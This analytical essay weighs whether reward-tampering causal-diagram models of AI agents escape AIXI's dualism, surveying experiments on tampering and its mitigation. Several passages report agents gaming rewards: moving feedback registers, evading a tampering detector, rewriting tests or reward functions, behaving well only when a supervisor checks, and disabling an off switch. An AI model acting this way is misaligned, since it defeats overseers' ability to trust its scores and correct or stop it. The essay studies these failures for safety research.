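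Armstrong then matches the two models. The fixed estimation procedure corresponds to $\rho$, and his environment corresponds to the other model's environment and the user's reward function combined. This supports Everitt's point that the labels belong to the designer. But it also supports the opposite reading, because in Armstrong's model, as in AIXI, a policy and an environment exchange actions and observations. If the feedback model translates into that form, it still has AIXI's interaction loop despite its extra nodes. Armstrong calls the correspondence informal, and it covers only the feedback model.

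The predictive model is better evidence that the critique was adopted. The circuit that calculates AIXI's reward was always part of the environment, so making it a variable conceded little. AIXI's beliefs about its environment come from its mixture of programs, which is part of the agent, and none of those programs can describe a change in the mixture. But in the 2021 diagram, the agent's first action can change the predictive model it will use for its second. An engineer's update, a faulty memory chip or the agent's own tampering can cause such a change. Anyone who says that Everitt and colleagues repaired only the reward channel has to explain why the diagram includes this node.

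A planning agent's next action depends on its objective, its predictions and the procedure that searches for the best plan. The 2021 diagrams represent the objective and predictions as changeable and leave out only the search procedure.

### The case for repair

Another reader of the 2019 version called its agent "partially embedded", because the agent explicitly models its reward function, but no other part of itself, as belonging to the environment. This description was nearly right, though one of the 2019 diagrams also had a node for the agent's memory. It does not fit the 2021 version, which added the predictive model.

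The same reader found the main idea simple and said people had discussed it online for at least a decade, but thought a detailed formal treatment might get machine-learning researchers to take it more seriously. The reader who thought the model was not fully naturalized worried that researchers kept solving the same problems, which might be a sign that the field was unhealthy. Everitt agreed that the solutions were not new. Earlier explanations were scattered over many papers with different formalisms, and he wanted to collect them, say which solution fits which problem, and prepare for experiments. His intended audience knew reinforcement learning better than the safety literature.

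Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2019 that giving an agent a known reward function brings reinforcement learning closer to decision theory and game theory, where agents usually know their own utility function. They also called it perhaps surprising that this change removes the incentive to tamper. The reader who had called the agent partially embedded made a sharper complaint, that these two remarks conflicted. This reader argued that the resulting algorithms were nearly pure decision theory, and that some researchers had worked on decision theory for years precisely because such agents can keep their goals stable. The reply was that many reinforcement-learning researchers do find the result surprising.

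This complaint describes the repair fairly accurately. AIXI adds up the rewards it receives in its percepts, while a current-RF agent calculates rewards itself from predicted states. The designer has replaced the reward channel with a utility function. But an agent can know its utility function and still be outside its world, as Alexei is when he plays a video game whose scoring rules he knows.

The way the recommended agent plans also supports the repair reading. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2016 that agents built on a dualistic view are typically "ignorant", and the combined model of 2021 uses their successors, TI-ignoring agents. The designer's model of the world therefore includes changes to the agent that the agent leaves out of its plans.

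A defender of the adoption reading can answer that the designer intended this ignorance. An agent that plans as if nothing could change its objective has no reason to stop its users from changing that objective, and seeing why requires a model that includes both the agent and the update. This is a good defence of the analysis but a weaker one of the agent, which is still ignorant in the 2016 sense.

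Hutter has not treated the question as settled either. His 2025 papers on AIXI's embeddedness failures and on embedded variants of AIXI take a different approach from the reward-tampering diagrams.

### Degrees of embedding

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) also gives "partially embedded" a technical meaning. An agent is dualistic if its actions directly affect only the state of the environment, and partially embedded if they also directly affect any other node, such as the reward signal or the agent's beliefs. Everitt commented on the proposal for the project.

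Majha and colleagues start with AIXI, which they call fully dualistic, and add more of the agent to the graph at each step. Each addition gives the agent new ways to wirehead, by which they mean corrupting its internal structure to get maximal reward without doing what the designer wanted.

| What the graph contains | What the agent can gain from changing |
|---|---|
| The observation and the reward signal | The reward signal |
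| Also the functions that produce them | The reward signal and the reward function |
| The same, with the reward now calculated from observations | Also the observations and the observation function |
| Also beliefs, with the reward now calculated from them | Also the beliefs and the procedure that updates them |

In the first two graphs, the agent has no reason to forge its observations, because no arrow leads from them to the reward. The third graph has such an arrow, so an agent can get more reward by making every place look like the most rewarding one.

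In the last graph, a cleaning robot gets more reward the tidier it believes the room is. It cannot increase its reward by closing its eyes, but if it can inspect its own memory, it might write in the belief that brings the most reward. Or it might replace the routine that updates its beliefs with one that takes every observation as evidence of a tidy room. Majha and colleagues say it is unclear whether perfect Bayesian updating would remove these incentives. The 2021 paper avoids this particular problem by rewarding the beliefs that the agent's *present* predictive model would form, so the agent gets no reward for a belief it later writes into its memory.

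Majha and colleagues tested the first three graphs with an approximation of AIXI that plans by sampling futures. The agent moves around a grid between 7 and 20 tiles wide, looking for a dispenser that gives a high reward with a fixed probability. The grid also contains a blue tile. In the original version, taken from an earlier demonstration, visiting the tile sets every later reward to about $10^{16}$, the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely. Majha and colleagues added versions in which the tile instead changes the reward function, the observations or the observation function. Agents with little computing power sometimes failed to visit the blue tile, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently did.

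These results confirm what the graphs predict, though it is hardly surprising that a reward maximiser goes to a tile that gives it enormous rewards. They are more useful for clarifying what "partially embedded" means. The agent in the grid approximates AIXI, and it counts as partially embedded because a tile in its world changes its reward. In this sense, partial embedding depends on what an agent's actions can affect and has little to do with how the agent reasons. AIXI itself would qualify in any world where it could tamper with its reward circuit, and Hutter warned in 2003 that it might do so. Calling an agent partially embedded therefore does not require accepting any part of the embedded-agency critique.

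The definition also covers some changes that a designer might welcome, such as an agent improving how it collects observations. The equations make each action depend on a policy $\pi_t$, but no arrow in any of the graphs lets an action change that policy. Majha and colleagues write that a theory of fully embedded agents has so far proved elusive, and suggest higher degrees of embedding as future work.

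### Easy and hard wireheading

Before the reward-tampering paper appeared, Demski had written a series of posts, *Stable Pointers to Value*, about how an agent's objective can refer to something people value without giving the agent a reason to tamper with the reference. In 2019, a reader pointed out that current-RF optimization solves what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. Everitt agreed and said the paper should have mentioned the connection.

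Demski's easy problem is reward function tampering in the 2019 sense, where the agent rewrites the function. His hard problem is feedback tampering, where the agent influences the information it uses to learn what to value. His "observation-utility agent" corresponds to the current-RF agent. Everitt could not fit RF-input tampering, the case of the fake diamonds on the lens, into Demski's distinction.

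This supports the repair reading less than it first appears to. One of the critique's two authors had classed the paper's best-known solution as a solution to the easy problem, but direct learning and the counterfactual reward function address the hard problem if their assumptions hold. The 2021 version even treats both problems as a single kind of tampering.

The paper's use of Demski's terms shows that it addresses a problem that a leading critic of AIXI also cared about, but not that it adopts his view of agents. Stable pointers belong to robust delegation, where a designer can make progress without settling what it means for an embedded agent to choose, or how it can model a world larger than itself.

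### From the policy to its ingredients

The causal graph in Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report went further by including a policy node that the world could change. According to a note on the report, the 2019 paper supersedes it, but neither the 2019 nor the 2021 diagrams of reward tampering have a policy node. In these diagrams, the agent's choices are decision nodes, and nothing in the world can change the rule the agent uses to make them.

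Suppose a robot can earn a reward of 1 in each of three steps, or make a risky move that earns 2 at once but crushes a circuit, after which the robot drives in circles and earns nothing. In the 2018 graph, the accident changes the policy node, so an agent that ignores such changes makes the risky move.

The 2021 diagram has no node for this damage, so the designer has to put it into the state. Once the circuit is crushed, the robot goes round in circles whatever action the agent selects. With the damage in the state, the agent expects 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 from the risky move and prefers the safe course, which is worth 3. A TI-ignoring agent also prefers the safe course, because it ignores only changes to its reward function and predictive model. A designer can represent any other replacement policy the same way, by having the state determine the robot's later movements.

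On this point, the loss of the policy node need not make the agent any more reckless. But AIXI can model the situation in the same way, since a program in its mixture may ignore the actions it receives. Both models still contain an agent whose decision rule nothing can change, although its choices no longer have any effect. The 2018 graph, by contrast, could represent the agent itself becoming a different agent.

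The 2018 graph allows the policy to change but leaves it to the modeller to say how. The 2021 diagrams model two of the policy's ingredients, the reward function and the predictive model, instead of the policy as a whole. They can therefore show how a change in either one alters the agent's behaviour, as when the robot starts to push out the diamonds it had just brought in. Everitt and colleagues needed this detail to work out which changes an agent would seek, resist or ignore.

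### Where the readings part

*Embedded Agency* criticises models in which the agent has a known functional relationship with its environment, can model it in every detail and never needs to reason about itself or its internal parts. A model of reward tampering could include some of these assumptions without the others. The two readings lead to different predictions on three points.

1. **The label on the reward function.** If Everitt is right that the labels are only a conceptual tool, the solutions should still work when nobody has marked off part of the world as the reward function. If the repair reading is right, they should depend on that mark, and on its being in the right place. Experiments in which the agent can influence every source of feedback, such as those of Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, bear on this.

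2. **The decision nodes and channels.** Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can "freely select" its actions, and they defend this as a fair description of humans, animals and robots. On the adoption reading, a decision node is a convenient way to describe a physical system that chooses. On the repair reading, it is AIXI's action tape in another form, and the old boundary is still there.

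3. **The agent in its own world model.** The adoption reading requires an agent that can represent itself, at least roughly, in a model small enough for it to hold. The repair reading expects that only the designer's diagram contains the agent's parts, while the agent that does the planning remains outside the world it plans for.

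## Whether the solutions depend on marking part of the world as the reward function

By claiming that the labels are only a tool for analysis, Everitt conflates how a designer recognises reward tampering with how an agent avoids it. A designer may need the labels to say that an agent has tampered, even if the agent's algorithm never uses them.

### Recognising tampering and avoiding it

Recognising tampering requires labelling part of the world as the reward function. According to Everitt and colleagues, reward function tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP" (Markov decision process). In the grid example, an agent can reverse the parameters that set the value of diamonds and rocks. A designer could describe the same grid as a puzzle in which stepping on certain tiles changes what the pieces are worth. The states, actions, rewards and best policy would be identical, but stepping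 on a tile would be a clever move. It counts as tampering only if the designer adds that the tiles are the implemented reward function and that the user expects the agent to leave them alone.

Everitt is right so far, since the algorithm for current-RF optimization contains neither of these additions. In the TI-ignoring version, the agent needs the reward formula, the current state, the current parameters and a model that predicts later states. It does not need to know what the user expects or to predict the later parameters.

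However, the designer still has to decide what belongs to the reward function and what belongs to the state. Suppose the designer counts the parameter tiles as part of the state and lets the agent freely query a single function that reads the tiles and then adds up the value of the pieces. For a future in which both parameters are +1 and the diamond and both rocks are in the goal area, the function returns 3, so the agent steps on the tiles just as a standard agent would. If the designer instead holds the parameters at their starting values, the same future is worth only 1, and the agent gains nothing by changing the tiles.

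A robot could have the same problem if its reward program read its weights from a separate settings file. When the robot runs the program on a predicted future, the program must use today's settings, not those in the predicted file. Querying the reward function is therefore not enough. The designer must also find everything the score depends on, apart from the task itself, and hold it fixed. Nobody has to label the tiles or the file, but someone has to decide what belongs to the function and what belongs to the things it scores, and the method fails if that decision is wrong.

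### Rewards stored in movable blocks

Standard reinforcement learning assumes *secure feedback*, meaning that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, dropped this assumption. Their group included Everitt, and their mathematical model, the corrupt-feedback MDP, extends the corrupt-reward model of 2017 to other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations. At each step the agent takes an action $A_t$ and submits a query $K_t$, which might ask how good some other action would have been. The true answer is $\delta(S_t,K_t)$, but the agent receives

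$$\tilde D_{t+1}=c\big(S_{t+1},K_t,\delta(S_t,K_t)\big).$$

The corruption function $c$ depends on the state that follows the agent's action, so the agent can influence it. The agent's designer may choose the feedback function $\delta$, but not the corruption or the true reward that the experimenters use to judge the agent.

REALab puts this model into a simulated 3D world where an agent walks through rooms and collects apples. The world has no reward channel, so a program writes each feedback value into a "register", usually a pair of blocks whose distance apart along one axis represents the value. The agent learns from the distance it reads, and it can push, carry or throw the blocks like other objects. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, while moving the other shifts all later readings.

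In the main task, small apples are worth 1. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. A standard reinforcement learner ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them off. An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator collected apples and ignored the blocks. A third agent, which received advice on the value of each action, collected apples until it happened to come close to a block, then picked it up.

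These agents had no labels showing which blocks were registers, but Kumar and colleagues had to know, because they measured tampering as the difference between the number written into a register and the number read from it. Even with that knowledge, they had no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism working. They recommend comparing each agent with a baseline and also looking at its true reward.

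REALab also did not test current-RF optimization, which requires the agent to receive far more information about its reward function than the single number a pair of blocks holds. The agents could not change their own source code or internal activations, and they could complete the tasks without finding out that the blocks moved. The experimenters had to adjust how far the blocks were from the apples to make tampering likely enough to study.

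### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues used REALab to test a method in which neither the agent nor its supervisor has to locate the reward function. The supervisor gives each action a score that accounts for its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to maximise its next score. The agent therefore has no reason to prepare to tamper later, but it may still benefit from an action that immediately falsifies its score.

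*Decoupled approval* is meant to remove this incentive too. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks the supervisor about the other, $k$. It learns only from the answer about $k$.

For example, suppose a supervisor gives work a score of 1 and pressing a button a score of 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to any score the agent receives. An agent scored on the actions it takes receives 10 for pressing and 1 for working, so it learns to press. If a decoupled agent presses the button half the time, its average score is $1+5=6$ when it asks about work and $0+5=5$ when it asks about pressing. The button raises both averages by 5, so work still looks better by 1.

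The proof assumes that corruption adds an amount $c_{s'}$ that depends on the next state $s'$ but not on the query. A policy-gradient method, which makes actions with higher scores more likely, then has the expected update

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)]=\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)].$$

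The corruption separates from the rest because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so raising some lowers others. The corruption therefore contributes nothing on average, and the agent learns on average exactly what it would have learned from uncorrupted scores. Uesato and colleagues also proved that a version based on Q-learning comes to prefer the actions the supervisor prefers, provided it corrects for asking about some actions more often than others.

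They tested both versions on the task with the locked door. They counted an episode as tampering if the written and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
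| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

An agent with a secure channel gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is probably a fair estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The best decoupled agent did no worse. Most of the improvement over the standard agent came from approval and short-sightedness, and the rest came from decoupling.

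The tampering detector shows the risk of labeling tampering by example. Uesato and colleagues trained it on episodes with and without tampering, and it caught every case of tampering by a standard agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The results for decoupled approval come from only two training runs per agent, and the supervisor was unusually good because it was a neural network that had learned from the true rewards. Uesato and colleagues think their assumption about corruption is too strong for many real situations. It fails if an action can raise the score for that action specifically, as when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is helpful. If the button adds 10 only to answers about pressing the button, an agent that presses half the time will get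 an average score of 5 for pressing and only 1 for work. If it presses less than one time in ten, work still scores higher. Uesato and colleagues suspect their method can handle such actions if they are rare enough, but have not proved it.

Decoupled approval therefore gives some support to Everitt's position, because the agent avoids tampering without being told which blocks carry its feedback. Instead of labelling those blocks, the designer relies on an assumption about how tampering changes the supervisor's answers, and that assumption can also be wrong.

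### Clean examples in place of labels

Current-RF optimization was tested in deep reinforcement learning only later. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) states that earlier work on the idea offered no practical evaluation, although Everitt, Kumar and Hutter had tried it in a small grid in 2019. The agent in the 2026 paper learns a model of a reward function from its experience instead of being given one to query.

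When the agent receives a reward that differs from what its model predicts, it makes two copies of itself and trains one with the new experience and the other without it. It then uses its current reward model and estimates of long-term value to score how each copy would behave. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience.

In their version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, diamonds are worth +1 and rocks −1, but a switch makes the observed reward for rocks +10. A copy of the agent that learns from the +10 starts to collect rocks. The agent's present model still assigns −1 to rocks, so the agent refuses to learn from the experience, even though nobody has told it that the switch is part of the reward function. Across four gridworlds and three simulated-robot tasks, these agents performed about as well as agents that learned from the true reward.

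The method depends on experiences without tampering, from which the agent first learns what to value. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected these in copies of the grids where tampering was impossible, and to make those copies they had to know what the switch did. In the one grid where they varied the amount of clean experience, 300 steps were enough, but with none the agent did no better than an ordinary learner. In the robot tasks, the agent could learn from random movements because they were unlikely to set off the faults that gave extra reward, so nobody had to sort the experiences first.

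These robot tasks are the best evidence that an agent can work without any part of the world being labelled as the reward function. They also show that tampering must be rare enough at the start for the agent to learn the intended reward first. If a false reward is part of normal experience, the agent will learn to value it too. The method also does not by itself prevent tampering with the inputs. In a grid where a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato, the method worked only after the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes.

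### Trained systems that tamper

Later experiments strongly suggest that trained agents will tamper if it is easy. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies agents whose reward is bounded, and in one set of tests all 80 reinforcement-learning agents used an option to tamper. In one setting, all 20 agents solved the task when they could not tamper, but only 1 of 20 did when they could. The best possible policy was to tamper once or twice and then reach the goal, but the trained agents kept tampering. When tampering was made less worthwhile, the median number of times agents tampered fell from about 39 to zero.

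In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit, then tested whether the models would rewrite their own reward function. They did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.137%, according to *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the training was artificial and the rate low, but that further training against such behaviour did not eliminate it.

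In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a language model learned to tamper during reinforcement learning. The researchers let it change the program that tested its code, and it learned to replace the tests with ones that any code would pass. They gave it this access to make the behaviour easy to study, and do not claim that real coding systems usually do the same.

Models also sometimes change tests without special training. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 145 clearly specified problems and 9 ambiguous ones. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted or modified the test file, though all three agents exploited the ambiguous problems much more often than the clear ones. Across a larger group of models, exploitation showed no significant trend over time. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses 20 small programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification,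 and forbids the agent from changing the test file. An agent can therefore pass every test only by violating the specification or the prohibition. Tampering with the tests is easy to recognise in both studies because someone has already marked a particular file as the scoring code.

None of these language models is a current-RF agent. A coding agent can often run its tests, so it has a function it can query, but its training does not make it choose actions according to the original tests. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, the model writes code, and a separate evaluation environment runs it and calculates the reward. Training reinforces whatever gets a high score, even when the tests have been altered. The model therefore corresponds to the standard agent of the 2021 paper, and its tampering is not evidence against current-RF optimization.

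A designer could imitate that method by keeping a copy of the original tests out of the model's reach and using the copy to calculate every reward. The model would then gain nothing by changing the tests. This is simple when the scoring code is a file with a known name, but it does not work if writing that code is part of the task.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *MONA*. A language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its first reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, and its second on whether the code passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same, and then code that passed them. The model was supposed to influence its own reward function by writing the tests, and no label on the test file would separate the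 good tests from the bad ones. It also could not have judged its plan by the current tests, because it had not written any yet.

The solution from Farquhar and colleagues descends from the approval methods in REALab. The model learns from a separate reward for each step, which may include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, but not its actual results. Writing easy tests then no longer earns the model a higher reward for its code. In ten training runs, models trained this way received a lower measured reward than ordinary ones but wrote code that did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests. A causal influence diagram of the method shows that the agent has no incentive to control later rewards, but still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer who judges its current step.

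## Whether decision nodes and fixed channels keep the old boundary

A trained agent can avoid tampering even if nobody has labelled its reward function. But it still acts through motors or outputs its designers chose in advance, and the model of the agent still divides its life into steps with one choice in each. AIXI has the same arrangement, with its two tapes and cycles. The 2018 and 2021 models keep it, as their authors acknowledge.

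### Time steps, channels and free choice

In 2018 Everitt and Hutter wrote that their method for finding faults assumes an "objective time for modeling sequential interactions, and objective action and observation channels". They warned of subtle errors if an agent defines time or these channels differently than its designer does, and left the problem to later work. The 2021 paper has the same limits. Everitt and colleagues write in its conclusion that they relied throughout on "discrete time, and well-defined action and observation channels". They also assume that the agent can "freely select" its actions.

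They expect that sufficiently short time steps will make little difference. This is plausible for the movement of a diamond, but current-RF optimization also relies on time steps to place the present reward function, $\Theta_1$, before the action $A_1$. Only this order prevents the agent from influencing $\Theta_1$. A real robot may need a second to compare its plans, and in that second an overheating processor could corrupt the file that holds the reward function. Dividing the second into a thousand steps does not settle which version of the file is the present one. The model omits the physical process of choosing because it treats choosing as instantaneous.

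Fixed channels raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a designer lists a robot's motor commands as its actions. The robot's processor also gives off heat and radio signals, which vary with what it is computing. If the robot could gain reward through those signals, the diagram would show that path only if the designer had thought of it. The absence of a path in the diagram would therefore not guarantee that the real robot has no influence on its reward.

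### The open mechanism of a decision node

In a causal model, each variable normally has a mechanism, a function that determines its value from its causes and from chance. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) gives decision nodes no such function "until one is selected by an agent". The analyst supplies it by calculating the expected utility of every policy that uses only the available information and inserting the best one. The diagram then becomes an ordinary causal model, in which the action is an event like any other.

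For example, if an angry post gets four clicks and a calm one gets two, a recommender that maximizes clicks will show the angry post. A training process on a company's computers causes the recommender to choose the post with more clicks, but the diagram doesn't include that cause.

A critic can therefore call the decision node a Cartesian element. AIXI's environment programs take actions as inputs, and the formula chooses those actions by maximising. In the diagram, too, the maximisation happens outside the graph, so no arrow can represent an influence on it. An embedded agent's choice, by contrast, comes from its circuits, which engineers, accidents or the agent's own earlier actions can alter. Even in the 2018 graph, where the world can change the policy node, evaluating a policy starts with setting that node from outside.

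Representing an action as a single node can affect which action looks best. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by setting its node in a causal graph and following the effects. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), treating the action as one indivisible node may be convenient in practice, but it is not clear that this identifies the best action. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. If a copy holds the other's action fixed, defecting gains it 1 in either case. But the copies run the same program, so they will act the same way and get either 2 each or 1 each. Setting one copy's action in the graph cuts its connection to the program that produces both actions.

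This shortcut does no harm when a robot is alone with some rocks and diamonds. The robot's designer can also reasonably defend the open mechanism as a forecast. The designer does not yet know which policy training will produce and assumes it will be a good one. That assumption does not imply that training happens outside the physical world. But the forecast then depends on what the training process responds to, which the diagram does not include.

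### A reward function that others can read

Hutter defined the agent and environment so that neither can access the other's work tape. The 2021 diagrams partly remove this separation by letting the environment change the agent's reward function and predictive model. They still assume that both are private, meaning that the environment cannot read them.

Without that assumption, the diagram needs an arrow from the second reward function to the next state, $\Theta_2 \to S_3$, which creates the path

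$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

The agent's first action changes its later reward function. Someone reads the new function and reacts, which changes the world and therefore the reward. Current-RF optimization does not block this path, because the agent's present reward function still scores $S_3$. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate.

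Suppose a robot's current reward function gives it a reward of 1 for each diamond in the goal area, and the robot can bring in one diamond by itself. A neighbour can read the reward function the robot will have at time 2. If that function rewards only rocks, the neighbour will deliver three diamonds because it expects the robot to move some rocks in return.

| Reward function at time 2 | Value to a TI-considering agent | Value to a TI-ignoring agent |
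|---|---|---|
| Diamonds, as now | 1 | 1 |
| Rocks only | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 |

The TI-considering agent predicts that its later self will move rocks and leave the robot's own diamond where it is. It makes the change anyway, since three diamonds are better than one. Under the privacy assumption, its only reason to influence its later reward function was to preserve it. That claim fails here, as does the claim that a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence the function at all. The TI-ignoring agent also overestimates the deal, because it expects its later self to fetch the fourth diamond.

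The claims about learning the intended reward function fail in a similar way. A direct learner was supposed to influence the user's data only to make them more informative. If others can read those data and act on them, the agent may also want to change the data to influence what others do. An agent with a counterfactual reward function may change its implemented reward function for the same reason, even though that function no longer determines its rewards. The claim that a TI-ignoring agent leaves its predictive model alone fails if others can read the model or the beliefs it forms.

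Other claims still hold. A standard agent may have reason to tamper with its reward function or inputs, and a TI-considering agent may have reason to preserve its predictive model, though no longer only for the sake of its later actions. The claim about history-based rewards does not depend on privacy either.

Everitt and colleagues accept that their assumptions will often not hold fully, and want designers to judge each case. Strictly speaking, no physical reward function is private, since the file that stores it takes up disk space and running it uses power. These effects matter only if they change the agent's reward. Where they do, the designer can add an arrow to the diagram and find the new path, so a readable reward function invalidates some of the paper's claims but not its method. It is harder to apply the diagrams when an observer inspects the agent's whole policy, for instance by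 running a copy of the agent in a simulator, because they have no node for the policy.

### When the world inspects or overrides the policy

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) models settings where the world can change an agent's action after the agent chooses it. In its modified-action Markov decision process, a function $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$ gives the probability that action $a$ happens in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. This function can represent a damaged motor, a supervisor who takes control, or an error introduced by compressing the policy to fit a small chip. Because $P_A$ depends on all of $\pi$, including what the agent would do in other states, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the policy.

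Langlois and Everitt asked which learning algorithms adapt to such modifications. An algorithm that searches directly for the policy with the highest total reward, as evolution strategies do, takes them fully into account. Q-learning ignores them. It looks for values that satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big],$$

and $P_A$ does not appear in this equation. The solution is therefore the best policy for a world without modifications. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning, with a separate value for every state and action, converges to this solution if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

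Sarsa replaces the best next action used in Q-learning with one drawn from the agent's behaviour, and the result depends on how that action is drawn. *Virtual* Sarsa draws it from the policy and, like Q-learning, ignores modifications. *Empirical* Sarsa uses the action that actually happened. It accounts for future modifications but not for any change to the action it is choosing now. There may also be no policy for it to converge to. In one example, the world overrides an action only if the policy chooses it with certainty, so no policy is best by its own values. These results refine the earlier suggestion that Sarsa produces TI-considering agents, since only empirical Sarsa responds to changes in its later behaviour.

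To test the theory, Langlois and Everitt built a small environment with a simulation and a real task. The agent chooses between them, and 10% of the time it gets the one it did not choose. In the simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In the real task, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Whenever the agent enters the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

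| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward implied by the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

All 100 training runs produced these policies. An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 1.8. Evolution strategies scored higher by behaving well in the simulation, where the supervisor looks, and exploiting the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt arguably prefer Q-learning and virtual Sarsa despite their low rewards, because these agents make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

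The same blindness is a disadvantage in other settings. In one further gridworld, an agent could disable its off switch, and in another it could drink whisky that made many of its later moves random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two algorithms avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can get both right by treating the whisky's effects as part of the environment's response to an action, and the switch as a modification of the action. This works only if the modification depends only on the policy's choice in the current state, so it fails for the supervisor in the simulation experiment, who looks at what the agent would do elsewhere.

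That supervisor takes the model beyond AIXI, whose environment programs receive the agent's actions but never its policy. However, Langlois and Everitt moved the boundary from the agent's actions to its learning algorithm. The policy replaces the action as the decision node, and a learning algorithm selects it. No event in the modeled world can turn Q-learning into Sarsa or damage the routine that updates the values.

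### Finding decision nodes by experiment

An analyst can test where the decisions are instead of assuming it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that wants profit would change its prices if its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider.

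To make this testable, Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to the causal graph. Each ordinary variable $V$ gets a mechanism variable $\tilde V$, which determines how $V$ depends on its causes. For a decision, this is the decision rule. Arrows may also run from one mechanism to another, so a decision rule can now have causes of its own. The procedure has three steps:

1. Change one variable or mechanism at a time, hold all but one of the others fixed, and draw an arrow wherever that one responds.
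2. For each arrow $\tilde W \to \tilde V$ between mechanisms, cut $W$ off from everything it affects. If $\tilde V$ still responds, $W$ matters for its own sake. Then cut $V$ off from everything it affects. If the response stops, $V$ was adapting because of its consequences. An arrow that passes both tests is called *terminal*.
3. Label $V$ a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and $W$ a utility if one leads out of its mechanism. Everything else is a chance variable.

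In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it therefore reaches the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

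If the experimenter swaps the two probabilities for the cheese and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials, the mouse starts going left. It also switches if the ice changes so that it usually slips, so its decision rule responds to both mechanisms. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice, which shows that position is only a means to an end. The mouse's response to the cheese probabilities doesn't depend on a further goal in this way. The procedure therefore labels the mouse's choice a decision and the cheese a utility, without being given those labels in advance.

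This answers part of the objection to decision nodes. The choice now has a mechanism with its own causes, and experiments can show that a decision node is in the wrong place. Kenton and colleagues describe such a mistake in an actor-critic system, where one component, the critic, predicts rewards and another, the actor, chooses actions based on those predictions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2019 that an apparently reasonable diagram treats only the critic as an agent. An analyst using that diagram would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world or its reward. The procedure finds two agents, or one if the analyst leaves out the internal variables, and at this coarser level the expected incentives reappear.

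The procedure also exposed a weakness in the earlier diagrams. *Agent Incentives* had proposed rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. But if engineers train the click model on data from past users, the way people change their opinions affects the click model, which affects the recommender's policy. The recommender then adapts to how its posts change people, and the original diagram doesn't show whether this happens. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, conclude that this kind of analysis is reliable only when no arrows lead into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. They list the 2021 reward-tampering paper among the applications that this problem casts doubt on.

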